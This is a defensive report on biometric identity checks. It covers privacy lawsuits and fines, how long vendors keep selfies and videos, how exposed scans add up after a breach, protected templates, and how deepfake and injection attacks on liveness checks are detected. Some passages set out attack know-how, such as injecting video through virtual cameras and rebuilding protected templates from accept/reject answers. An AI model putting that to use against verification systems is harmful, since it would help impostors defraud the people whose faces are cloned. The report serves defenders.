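Texas has obtained the largest sums. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in 2024 over face recognition in photographs, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle biometric and other privacy claims. If Texas treated each of the 100,000 customers in the earlier example as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, or 25 times the Illinois figure for negligence. But any penalty depends on whether the attorney general chooses to sue, and these two cases were against very large technology companies. The Texas law also exempts voiceprints held by financial institutions,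 though not their scans of face geometry.

The FTC can protect raw recordings more directly. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had promised to delete the pictures and videos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. The order required Everalbum to delete those files, face templates it had computed without consent, and the recognition models it had trained on users' photographs. The FTC did not fine Everalbum because it generally cannot do so for a first violation of this kind. A verification vendor that broke a promise to delete selfies could face a similar order, but the FTC would have a harder case against one that openly said it would keep them for three years.

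In Europe, the GDPR gives extra protection to a face template used to identify someone, but its storage limitation principle also applies to photographs and videos. That principle fits the cloning threat best, because a regulator can object to an unnecessary archive of liveness videos before anybody steals it. Individuals can claim compensation too, but the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that they must show some damage. It later accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

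European-style fines can still be small per person. In 2025 the British regulator, which enforces a similar law, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach that affected 6.6 million people, or about £2 each. A fine also goes to the government, while a BIPA settlement pays customers and their lawyers.

### Consent forms, deletion and the amount stored

Consent forms have changed most clearly since the first vendor suits. ID.me has Illinois-specific language, Entrust has a separate policy for American users, and Kraken asks for consent in North America. These practices all fit a law that requires a written release. The lawsuits are the most likely reason for them, although other state laws also require consent.

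Davis signed up for Binance in January 2021, the year after Jumio's $7 million settlement, and he alleged that he still received no notice. No court had tested his allegation when Judge Wood ruled, so it may be wrong. If it is right, the first settlement did not stop Jumio from doing the same thing for another client.

BIPA probably explains why many vendors' policies limit retention to three years, but suits over retention are harder to bring in federal court than suits over missing consent forms. In *Cisneros*, Easterbrook noted that, under an earlier ruling, customers have no standing there to sue merely because a company failed to publish its retention schedule. Another Seventh Circuit decision, *Fox v. Dakkota* (2020), did allow a suit over unlawful retention itself.

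There is little sign that the lawsuits reduced the number of stored photographs and videos. Vendors such as Entrust may still keep them for up to three years. A modest effect is possible, since no one appears to have published counts from before and after the lawsuits. For example, a company that wanted to avoid computing templates might have dropped its face check.

BIPA is unlikely to have a large effect, because a vendor's cheapest response is to improve its consent form. Suppose a vendor has been scanning the faces of 100,000 Illinois customers without consent. Adding a proper consent form costs very little and removes most of the risk of a $100 million consent claim from future customers. Deleting customers' selfies after a week would reduce the harm from a theft but would not remove that claim, because the violation occurred when the vendor computed the face templates.

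### Deterrence or paperwork

Plaintiffs argue that fixed damages make companies take care before anyone suffers. Illinois lawmakers gave the same reason for treating biometrics differently, saying that a person whose data has been stolen "has no recourse". The argument is stronger because stolen faces are hard to trace. Suppose a vendor's carelessness leads to $10 million of fraud, and victims can trace 2% of it to the vendor. If they had to prove the source, the vendor would pay only $200,000, which might be less than the cost of better security.

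Fixed damages solve the tracing problem but can far exceed the harm. With 100,000 customers, the same vendor could owe $100 million for negligence, ten times the cost of the fraud. It could owe that much even if no fraud or theft had occurred. Lawyers who defend financial companies have complained of "lottery-ticket-sized awards" (Law360's *Financial Industry Must Beware Rising BIPA Litigation Tide*).

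The industry's argument that the suits punish paperwork errors is strongest when the customer knew about the scan and lost nothing. The app displayed a notice to Kuklinski that it was analyzing biometric data, and Cisneros did not claim that anyone had leaked hers. Still, the missing details matter, because a customer who learned that the vendor planned to store her data for three years might open her account at a branch instead.

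Pindrop's *Good AI vs Bad AI* makes a different argument. Read literally, BIPA would require a caller's written consent before software could check his voice, and a criminal with a cloned voice would never give it, so the law would protect the impostor. Pindrop has an obvious interest in the exemption it won, but the problem is real, especially if courts follow *Delgado* and apply BIPA whenever a company could identify the speaker.

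The argument justifies checking a caller's voice without his consent, but not keeping the result for years or exempting a vendor from every other duty in the statute, including secure data storage. Illinois could allow a fraud check without consent and require the company to delete a cleared caller's voiceprint as soon as the call ends. To make a stolen archive less useful for cloning, lawmakers would also have to limit how long the company could keep call recordings.

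## Keeping less: deletion, on-device matching and protected templates

Companies can store less before lawmakers require it. The surest protection is never to store the recordings, an option some vendors already sell. Deleting them quickly also helps, though much less when an intruder has access for months. Researchers have worked extensively on protecting templates, but impersonators need templates less than any other part of the record.

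### How many scans an intruder can copy

Suppose a company scans *r* documents a month and keeps each scan for *D* months. An intruder who breaks in finds *r* × *D* scans in storage. If he stays for *T* months and copies each new scan before the company deletes it, he gets another *r* × *T*. The number of exposed scans is therefore:

*E* = *r* × (*D* + *T*)

IDScan.net performs about 21 million checks a month and says the thieves had access for about five months. With 12 months' retention, they could have copied 21 million × (12 + 5) = 357 million scans. With retention near zero, they could still have copied about 105 million. If the company had written nothing to storage, there would have been no stored scans to copy.

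| Retention period | Intruder inside for five months | Intruder inside for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 861 million | 757 million |
| 12 months | 357 million | 253 million |
| 30 days | 126 million | 22 million |
| Eight hours | 105 million | 0.9 million |
| Nothing stored | 0 | 0 |

Fast deletion reduces the loss from a break-in most when the company also detects the intruder quickly. Cutting retention from 12 months to eight hours reduces the loss by about 70% if the intruder stays for five months, but by more than 99% if the company catches him within a day.

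These figures count scans rather than people, and the model's estimate is a maximum. IDScan.net kept everything by default, so its archive should have gone back years, yet Nexus listed only about 170 million documents. Some checks probably leave no image, some clients delete theirs, and the company's *Notification of Data Security Incident* says the incident involved access to only "a portion" of its cloud.

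None of these policies would stop a thief who intercepts scans before they are stored. In five months he would get the same 105 million scans whether the company kept them for a year, for a moment or not at all. Krebs concluded that the thieves were taking images from IDScan.net in real time. They may have intercepted the scans, or they may have copied each file soon after the company stored it, which storing nothing would have prevented.

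### Deleting after the decision

Some companies already delete documents within days. SheerID, which checks whether people are students or members of the military, normally deletes uploaded documents seven days after it finishes reviewing them, according to its *Data retention and privacy settings*. At IDScan.net's volume, a seven-day archive would hold about five million scans.

Even when a company sets a short retention period, some data can remain for longer. Entrust's *Identity Verification Privacy Statement* says that Entrust deletes personal data once it has authenticated the person or she has abandoned the application, which is much sooner than under the company's policy for American users. But its sub-processors, the companies it hires to handle some of the data, follow their own schedules. Plaid lets clients set a period after which it automatically redacts data from completed sessions,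 but if a customer photographs her license and then gives up, the picture might stay until somebody redacts it by hand.

Data is harder to delete from backups than from the main database. Authenticate promises to destroy backup copies too, and one of its methods is cryptographic erasure. In this method, a company encrypts the data and later destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten ones. The method fails if a thief has already copied the key, and no deletion method can remove files the thief has already decrypted.

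### Storing a result instead of an image

A bar needs to know that a customer is over 21, but it doesn't need a picture of her license afterwards. With tokenization, the business stores the result of the check, sometimes with a code that stands for the document, and discards the image. IDScan.net sells a mode of this kind on its more expensive plans. Clients on the cheapest plan can choose only between collecting everything and collecting nothing, according to *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*

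VeriScan clients on every plan can replace the stored ID number with a hash, a code computed from the number that is the same each time. VeriScan can then recognize a returning license without storing its number. The setting is off by default and covers only the number, and a client that also keeps scans of the card still has the number in the image.

Hashing a license number may not keep it secret. If a state's license numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a thief could hash every one and look for matches. A company can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the calculation and storing that value separately. Even if a thief recovers the number, it doesn't give him an image of the person's face to clone.

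Keefner's group expects vendors to start advertising that they keep nothing and charging extra for retention, the reverse of current pricing. This would give small businesses a reason to choose the safer setting. Keefner also told Krebs that a kiosk can't be the source of a listing like the one on Nexus if it keeps nothing. He is right about stored files, but malicious software on the kiosk could still copy licenses as customers present them.

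### Matching on the customer's phone

A phone can keep the customer's template, compare her face with it and send the bank only the result. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for US government services, recommend this kind of local comparison because attacks on a central system can reach more people. To steal templates stored on phones, a thief would have to break into each phone separately. Criminals do attack individual phones, as they have with the GoldPickaxe malware, but each victim takes some effort.

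The guidelines are stricter about voice comparison, which they prohibit as a way to log in. An agency that follows them doesn't need to store voiceprints for that purpose. It may still record its calls, however, and recordings are more useful than voiceprints for cloning a voice.

Local matching can confirm that the person holding a phone is the one who registered on it, but it can't establish who that person is when they open an account. An impostor could register his own face on his own phone and pass every check, so someone has to compare the customer with a document or an official record at least once.

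Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy* describes what happens when a user adds an ID card to the Wallet app. The phone takes a Live Photo of her, checks the quality of a still frame and sends the frame, encrypted, to the government authority that issued the card. The authority compares it with the picture it has on file. The authority's own privacy policies then apply to the selfie, but it already has her portrait, so no new company needs to build an archive of faces.

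A bank that relies on the phone's match result also has to trust the phone, which may belong to the attacker. The sellers on Telegram offered ways to tamper with both phones and banking apps. Matching on the vendor's server is harder to tamper with, but it requires sending the customer's picture there.

Some users evidently prefer to keep their picture on their own device. Discord stopped working with Persona after a backlash against age checks that took place off the user's device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors*. Persona said it had deleted the data immediately, but users had no way to confirm this. With on-device checks, outside researchers can at least examine what an app sends from the phone.

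A smart card can also do the matching, but its small memory and slow processor may reduce accuracy. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) tested templates of only 64 and 128 bits on 412 images of 55 people.

| Template | Genuine matches accepted when 1% of strangers pass | Genuine matches accepted when 0.1% of strangers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 83.6% | 70.9% |
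| 128 bits | 83.6% | 65.5% |

The longer template should have done at least as well as the shorter one, so the last column probably reflects the small sample. The results are still far from NIST's standard, which allows at most one stranger in 10,000 to be accepted and sets a goal of rejecting fewer than 5% of genuine users. A phone has room for much longer templates, so limited template length should not reduce its accuracy.

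### Encrypting the archive and moving the key

A company that needs a central archive can encrypt it and keep the key on a different machine. Ordinary encryption is enough for photographs and videos, which employees seldom open. Templates are harder to protect this way because the software has to compare them at every login. Homomorphic encryption solves this by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

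*IDFace* (2025) uses this approach for searching a database of faces. One server stores the encrypted templates, and a separate key server holds the secret key. A thief who copies the whole database and the public encryption key can't distinguish the data from random strings. To decrypt the templates, the thief would also have to break into the key server.

Encryption does much less against someone who logs in as an authorized user, because the system decrypts records for that user. DocketWise, a software company that serves immigration law firms, confirmed that an intruder had used valid credentials to copy data repositories. A vendor may also be able to take data itself, and encryption cannot stop it if it holds the key. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, reports that a vendor for airport checkpoints could extract images of travelers' passports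 and licenses without the agency knowing. The auditors' finding that the vendor had this access is not evidence that it took any images.

A key server is more useful if it also limits how many records each account can open. If the limit were 100 an hour, an intruder with one account's stolen credentials would get about 360,000 records in five months instead of 105 million. The intruder would probably also set off an alarm, since few employees need to open 100 licenses an hour through the night.

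### Templates that a company can cancel

A customer can't replace her face the way she can replace a stolen password. The international standard for this problem is ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). Under it, companies should protect templates so that a thief can't recover the original biometric from them (irreversibility) or tell that entries in two databases belong to the same person (unlinkability). Companies should also be able to cancel a template and issue a different one from the same face (renewability).

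The standard also covers keeping biometric data and identity details in separate databases, and describes 11 arrangements for storing and comparing templates on servers, customers' devices and tokens such as smart cards. It does not cover general management of encryption keys, although several of these protections depend on it.

PolyProtect, a scheme that several research teams have evaluated, is one way for a company to cancel a template. The software divides the template into groups of numbers and combines the numbers in each group using a secret formula. For example, it could split each of the invented four-number templates from earlier into two pairs and apply the customer's secret formula, such as 3*a*² − 5*b*, to each pair (*a*, *b*).

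| Source | Original template | Protected template | Distance from the protected selfie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her selfie | (0.12, −0.80, 0.45, 0.31) | (4.04, −0.94) | 0 |
| Her license photo | (0.15, −0.76, 0.41, 0.35) | (3.87, −1.25) | 0.35 |
| A stranger's photo | (−0.52, 0.10, 0.63, −0.22) | (0.31, 2.29) | 4.94 |

The protected templates still distinguish her from the stranger. If a thief steals hers, the bank can change the formula to −4*a* + 2*b*², which turns her selfie into (0.80, −1.61), so the stolen numbers no longer match. Even if the thief also has the old formula, he has only two equations for four unknown numbers, so many templates would fit.

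Real systems have to balance accuracy against irreversibility. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), a face template of 512 numbers became 74 protected numbers when the groups did not overlap and 506 when they overlapped as much as possible. More overlap made face recognition more accurate, but with 506 equations for 512 unknowns, an attacker who has the formula has much less to guess than with 74.

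*A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026) recommends an intermediate overlap as generally the best compromise. It also found that some secret formulas protect a template better than others, and that choosing them by a strict test made the templates appreciably harder to invert, with minimal effect on accuracy.

A company that cancels a template needs the customer's face again to compute a new one. It must either ask her to repeat the enrollment, as the smart-card system does, or keep her photograph, which would be more useful to a thief than the template. NIST also notes that few template protection products are available.

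### Rebuilding a template from yes-or-no answers

An attacker may not need to steal a protected template to reconstruct it. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) assume in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* that the attacker can submit made-up templates in the victim's name and learn only whether the system accepts each one. Each answer narrows down what the real template could be. In tests with two common face-recognition models, the attack reconstructed between 97.6% and 100% of the targets' templates almost exactly, depending on the setup.

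The basic attack needed more than 10,000 attempts per person, while a version that used an AI model of what faces look like needed about 2,000. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, turned reconstructed templates into pictures of faces, which passed the system's check more than 98% of the time.

Encrypting the template doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack uses the system's answers rather than the stored template. The researchers expect it to work against any protection that keeps recognition accurate. But the attacker must be able to send lists of numbers directly to the matching software and must have access to the model that computes templates. A bank's app normally accepts only pictures from a camera, so the most likely attackers are insiders and people who have already taken over part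 of the system.

Limits on failed attempts should stop many of the rest. The attack cannot begin in earnest until the system has accepted one made-up template. At NIST's error rate of one in 10,000, this would take about 10,000 tries on average, but NIST has agencies disable face login after at most 100 consecutive failures. A bank should also limit total attempts, because a count of consecutive failures restarts after each success. It should keep similarity scores secret too, because the best attack needed only about 50 attempts when the system revealed them.

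### The measures against real breaches

Which measure would have helped in the breaches described earlier depends on how the thieves got in and how long they stayed. Mercor's intruders apparently had access for only days, so most of what they took must already have been in storage, and prompt deletion would have removed most of it. AU10TIX left working credentials online for over a year. If an intruder had used them for 12 months, cutting retention from 12 months to one would have reduced the number of exposed records by less than half.

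| Measure | Thief copies the stored files once | Thief has stolen credentials | Thief stays for months | What the company still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast deletion | Gets only recent records | Gets only recent records | Gets every new record | Recent recordings, and perhaps subcontractors' copies |
| Result only | Gets no images | Gets no images | Gets images only by intercepting them | Outcomes, times and codes |
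| Matching on the phone | Finds no central templates | Finds no central templates | Must attack phones separately | Possibly a picture from enrollment |
| Encryption with a separate key | Gets unreadable files | Can read whatever the account can decrypt | Has time to look for the key | The whole archive |
| Protected templates | Gets templates that are hard to invert | May also get the secret formulas | May be able to query the matching software | Any photographs and videos it has kept |

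Whichever measure a company chooses, it has to cover every copy, including any that a customer-support vendor holds, as in the Discord case.

### Audits, repeat offenders and deepfake detectors

Banks and vendors keep recordings partly because compliance departments want something to show an auditor. In the United States, though, a description of the document and the result of the check should meet the federal rule, and a bank could have the vendor sign this record so that nobody can alter it later. A vendor executive quoted by Bloomberg Government said that clients also ask for audits of how data is retained and redacted, so audits can also be a reason to delete data.

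This approach doesn't work under the stricter European rules, or for video identification calls in India and Germany. A text record also can't show whether a face swap fooled the check. A bank could keep the video for a few months, encrypted under a key that its everyday systems can't use, and accept weaker evidence in later disputes.

Fraud teams have a stronger case for keeping images, since they use old ones to catch people who open accounts under several names. A hashed ID number won't help them, because a criminal with ten licenses has ten different numbers. But they don't need to keep every customer's data for the same length of time. Patronscan, which scans IDs for bars, keeps customers' data for 21 days, or up to five years if they are flagged, according to EFF's *Why Are Gay Bars Building Databases of Their Patrons?* (2026).

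If a company with 21 million scans a month flagged 1% of them, this policy would leave about 27 million scans in storage, compared with 1.26 billion if the company kept them all for five years. But the company would lose the earlier images of a criminal whom nobody suspected within the first three weeks. EFF regards even the smaller databases as a grave privacy threat, and an honest customer whom a bar flags by mistake could stay in one for years.

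Protected templates might let fraud teams search for repeat offenders without storing unprotected templates. Using a different secret formula for each person prevents this search, because the same face produces unrelated templates under different formulas. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026) found that a single formula for the whole system makes the search possible. Carefully chosen formulas kept the templates hard to invert, but made recognition less accurate than random formulas did. The company also loses unlinkability within its own database, because the search works by linking templates from the same face.

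Some deepfake detectors, including the one from Amada and colleagues, compare the live face with an image already on file. When a customer opens an account, that image can be the submitted document photo, which the bank can delete after the decision. For later logins, the bank has to either keep a reference image for as long as the person is a customer or ask for the document again. The comparison needs only one still picture, so it does not justify keeping liveness videos or sound, though one picture is often enough to clone a face.

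## Detecting a false face at the moment of use

Deleting recordings doesn't help a customer whose face has already leaked or appears on her public profiles, so her bank also has to recognize a false face when somebody uses it. The best liveness products stop nearly all the photos, screens and masks that testers hold up to a camera. Injected video is harder to stop, and there is little independent evidence of how well commercial products detect it. A genuine recording of the victim is especially hard to detect because it contains no AI-made flaws.

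### Five checks on one selfie video

Suppose an impostor applies for an account in a customer's name. The vendor can ask five questions about the video it receives:

1. Are the phone and the app genuine? A phone's secure hardware can sign a statement that nobody has modified the phone or the app, which is called attestation. The vendor can also look for an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone on a computer.
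2. Does the video come from a real camera? Software can pose as a camera and supply any video the attacker chooses. Such software is called a virtual camera.
3. Is a live person present? A liveness check looks for signs of paper, a screen or a mask, and may ask for movements.
4. Is the face synthetic? A detector looks for the flaws of generated video, such as flicker or a badly blended edge around the face.
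5. Does the face match the document, or the picture the bank already holds?

| Check | Copy shown to a real camera | Genuine recording, injected | Live face swap, injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and app | No help | Helps if the attacker altered the phone or app, or used an emulator | Helps in the same cases |
| Camera source | No help | Main defense | Main defense |
| Live person | Main defense | Helps if the app's instructions are unpredictable | Limited help, because the attacker can follow instructions |
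| Synthetic face | Helps if the copy is AI-made | No help | Helps |
| Face match | No help if the copy is good | No help | Little help |

When an attacker holds a screen up to a phone, the phone, app and camera are all genuine, so the vendor depends mainly on the liveness check. An injected video has no paper texture or screen glare for that check to detect.

Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, explained that current liveness checks easily recognize when the camera is pointed at a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera instead (Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*).

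### What the standards test

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing defenses against presentation attacks. A laboratory holds copies of faces up to a real camera and reports the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. The standard specifies how to measure these error rates but sets no pass mark.

Injection attacks have a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, which the European Committee for Standardization published in 2024 as *Biometric data injection attack detection*. According to its introduction, it was meant to fill a gap in the ISO/IEC 30107 series, which describes nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system but deals only with attacks that a person physically presents to the sensor.

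Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a product would pass the other. In ISO/IEC 30107-3 testing, the laboratory never replaces the camera signal, so a product can score perfectly without checking where its video comes from. A product can also pass under CEN/TS 18099 without being tested against printed photos, because presentation attacks are left to the ISO series.

CEN/TS 18099 distinguishes the way an attacker injects data from the false data itself. According to Persona (2026), the specification has three levels. At the lowest, a company only has to state that its product meets the minimum technical requirements. The middle level requires tests with at least 10 different fakes and two injection methods, and the highest requires at least 15 fakes and three methods. A bank whose vendor claims to comply should ask which level the product reached.

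Evaluators also rate how difficult an attack is, based partly on access to the victim's biometric characteristics. A leaked archive of liveness videos would presumably lower the difficulty rating of some attacks.

Two other documents cover the whole identity check. In TS 119 461, the European standards organization ETSI (2025) sets rules for checking the identity of people who use services such as electronic signatures. A remote check that relies on an identity document must:

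- capture live video of the person's face;
- detect presentation attacks;
- detect artificially generated or manipulated faces;
- prevent and detect injection.

ETSI does not accept a pre-recorded video of the face. It also requires independent testing of injection detection under CEN/TS 18099, according to Rantahalvari and colleagues. LSTI, one of the certifiers, says in *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?* that auditors use the testing laboratory's reports as evidence in a two-year certification cycle.

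ETSI's rules improve security partly by making companies record more. If a customer uses a physical document, the company must film both the document and her face, because ETSI considers a still photo of the document insufficient. An impersonator would find this footage useful if the company kept it.

In the United States, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63A-4, allows fewer than 7% of presentation attacks to succeed in a test that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3. For face matching, it allows at most one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100.

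NIST sets no such limit for injection. Companies must use technical controls that increase confidence in the camera, such as detecting virtual cameras, but NIST only recommends attestation. Companies must also analyze all submitted media for signs of forgery. They have to test their automated image analysis against available fakes and tell client agencies the miss rate on request, but NIST sets no maximum for that rate.

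| Document | Presentation attacks | Injection attacks | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Defines how to test and report, with no pass mark | Not covered | Laboratories and researchers |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Not tested | Defines tests at three levels | Laboratories, above the lowest level |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | Requires detection | Requires prevention and detection | Auditors, using laboratory reports |
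| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Fewer than 7% may succeed | Requires controls, with no maximum error rate | Independent bodies test the biometric software; companies test their forgery detectors |

Injection testing is still new. The American laboratory iBeta began offering tests under CEN/TS 18099 in June 2026, and an ISO/IEC standard is due in 2027 (Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026)). That standard will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. ISO has also approved work on a separate standard for testing deepfake detection. For now, a bank may find it easier to get a certificate that covers the masks and screens its vendor already handles well than one that covers injected video.

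### Tests of commercial products

The US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally, a public test of liveness products, included six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which do not. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems but only one of the passive systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks.

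| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | About 6% |

Paravision's result is good evidence that a passive check can work well, but the other 11 passive systems all fell short of the minimum standard for stopping attacks. A bank can therefore learn little from a "passive liveness" label.

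The department did not name the systems in its results. A bank can't find its vendor's result unless the vendor identifies itself, and vendors are more likely to do so after a good result. This part of the test also covered only presentation attacks, so even Paravision's score doesn't show how well its system would detect injected video.

There is less independent evidence on injection. Firc and colleagues cite 2024 research in which injected video defeated liveness software used in mobile apps, even when the vendor advertised an active test. Sensity reported in 2022 that face swaps had beaten most of the commercial checks it tried. That report helped draw attention to the problem, but Sensity sells deepfake detection, and both the attacks and the defenses have changed since then.

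### Camera behavior and phone movement

Four recent studies measured defenses that could supplement an ordinary liveness check. Two of them ignore the face and look at the equipment.

In December 2025, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the verification company Verigram published a test of virtual camera detection in web browsers. Their software requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate, then records how the camera responds. A physical camera usually takes time to adjust. A virtual one often responds faster, or reports a change that it has not made. A trained model uses these responses to predict whether the camera is real.

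The team collected 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of them for testing. The model's errors depended on how strict the team made it:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

No bank could turn away two thirds of its honest customers, so the model is usable only at a setting that misses many attacks. The last row is also unreliable, because the test set held roughly 560 attacks and 0.1% of that is about half an attack. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say that training on more data noticeably improved the results, and they recommend the method as one layer among several. They did not test it on injection routes that avoid virtual cameras.

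The phone's motion sensors are another source of evidence. In May 2026, Rantahalvari and colleagues published a study of 375 selfie captures by 30 people, who all sat down and used the same model of phone. The software learned what normal movement looks like from genuine captures, and the team then tried three stand-ins for attacks. The method that accepted the fewest of them rejected 2.4% of genuine captures and performed as follows:

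| Stand-in for an attack | Number tested | Accepted as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount, facing a screen | 6 | 0 |
| Phone in the hand, facing a screen | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Genuine movement, out of step with the selfie | 18 | 14 (78%) |

Averaging the three types equally gives an acceptance rate of 32%. Another method rejected no genuine captures but accepted 43.8% of the stand-ins. The bottom row is the most relevant to injection and has by far the worst result, though the team did not test a real injection attack.

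The movements also helped identify the person holding the phone. The best method had an equal error rate of 1.07%, although each person's captures came from one session on one phone. A vendor that stored motion data to catch impostors might therefore be creating another biometric record.

### Random gestures and comparison with a stored face

The other two studies analyzed the video itself. Both report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen fake than to a randomly chosen genuine video. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

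Firc and colleagues' October 2026 study of live face swaps, described earlier, also included 36 genuine sessions, for a total of 108. Six volunteers held still for two seconds, then performed a random series of actions. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while they held still and 0.988 when the team averaged its scores over the actions. Movement apparently made flaws in the swapped faces easier to detect.

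The complete system missed only two of the attacks but rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11.1%. The test had only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, so these rates could be quite different for a bank's customers.

Turning or leaning the head, alone or with another action, tended to produce the highest scores, while smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face reduced the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840 against one of the two face-swap programs, which had a feature for handling objects in front of the face. NIST suggests that staff on video calls ask people to move an object between the camera and their face, but this may already be less useful against some software.

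The attackers also took longer to complete each action. Their median time was 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine users. Part of the difference was the time it took to generate and transmit the fake. Timing alone gave an AUC of only 0.732, and a bank that relied on it might wrongly flag customers who move slowly.

The July 2025 detector from Amada and colleagues compares the video with a registered image, a picture of the customer that the system assumes is genuine. It computes a template for each of 64 frames and measures its distance from the registered image's template and from the next frame's. The templates should stay fairly steady for a real person but may drift for a fake face.

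The team trained the detector on a Korean collection of real and fake videos. Its AUC was 0.957 on people from that collection who were not in the training data, but between 0.76 and 0.85 on three other collections. Its performance fell little when image quality was poor. The heaviest blurring reduced its AUC by about 0.04 on one collection, compared with 0.29 and 0.34 for two rival detectors, though both rivals had higher AUCs before blurring.

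The registered images in these tests came from other videos of the same people, not from identity documents. An impostor opening an account may make his fake from the document photo itself, which could make the fake and the photo harder to tell apart. The method also fails if the registered image is false. Two of the Hong Kong fraud rings altered the portrait on the card and then showed their real faces.

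### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank runs 100,000 checks, and 100 of them are attacks. If its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine customers, it will flag 95 attacks and 999 genuine customers.

- There are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- There are 99,900 genuine customers, and it wrongly flags 999.
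- It therefore raises 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is 8.7%, or about one in 11.

The false alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The same calculation shows how the measured systems might perform at this rate of attack.

| System | Attacks caught, of 100 | Genuine customers flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
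|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Paravision, presentation attacks | 98 | Under 500 | At least 16% |
| Random gestures, live face swaps | 97 | About 11,100 | 0.9% |
| Virtual camera detection, missing 10% | 90 | About 14,600 | 0.6% |

A bank can't treat a false-face alarm as proof of fraud. It could ask the customer to try again, run a different check or have an employee look at the video. NIST recommends manual review to catch the detection software's mistakes. Reviewers need the recording, so the bank would have to keep flagged videos for a few days.

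Combining checks helps if they make different mistakes. If a second detector with the same error rates examined only the 1,094 flagged cases, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag about 90 attacks and 10 genuine customers. The bank would then miss about 10 attacks instead of five. A bad camera or poor lighting could cause errors in both detectors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

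Attacks also come in bursts. If 5% of the checks on one day were attacks, 83% of the original detector's alarms would be real. A bank could reasonably be stricter on such a day.

An attacker's chance of getting in rises with each retry. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, NIST's limit for presentation attacks, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 52% chance of getting in within ten attempts. A bank therefore needs to limit attempts per person and per device, however good its detector is.

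### An attacker with a genuine recording

If the impostor has the customer's own liveness video from a leaked archive, the face match will probably succeed, and Amada and colleagues' comparison with a registered image should match the customer in every frame.

If the impersonator plays the video on a screen in front of a phone, a good liveness check has a strong chance of detecting the screen. If he injects the video directly into the data feed, the vendor has to detect that the signal did not come from a camera, or rely on random instructions, which a fixed recording seldom matches.

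He could instead use the recording to make a live face swap, which can follow the instructions. But the video would then be synthetic, so a forgery detector might catch it. An unaltered recording avoids the detector but has trouble with random instructions. A vendor that uses both checks is therefore much better protected than one that relies on either alone. Firc and colleagues' results support this combination, although they tested only two face-swap programs.

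A vendor could also store a short digital fingerprint of each video, without keeping the video itself, and reject any video it receives twice. This would catch only recordings that the same vendor had already processed, and an edited copy might get through.

### When the attacker controls the phone or app

Many of these defenses depend on information from the customer's phone, which an attacker who controls the phone or has altered the app may be able to falsify. Rantahalvari and colleagues say that motion data alone cannot stop an attacker who holds a real phone normally and replaces only its video.

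Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses too, but think the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. That seems optimistic given the market in bypass services, where one skilled person can do the work once and sell the result to many customers who couldn't do it themselves.

Attestation is the check most directly aimed at an altered phone or app. It is hard to forge when the phone's secure hardware signs the statement, but a bank that required it would turn away some honest customers with old or modified phones. It also doesn't detect what is in front of the lens, so a genuine phone running a genuine app can still film a screen showing a false face.

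Checks that run on the vendor's servers keep working after the phone is compromised. In Firc and colleagues' system, the browser only displays the instructions and records the video, while the server chooses the actions and does all the analysis. An attacker who controls the phone can send any video, but it still has to pass the server's checks.

The vendor then depends mostly on random instructions to catch an injected recording, and mostly on the forgery detector to catch a live face swap. The detector may do worse on face-swap software it was not trained on. If the result is doubtful, the bank can still ask the applicant to come to a branch.

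## Replacing recordings with signed credentials and device keys

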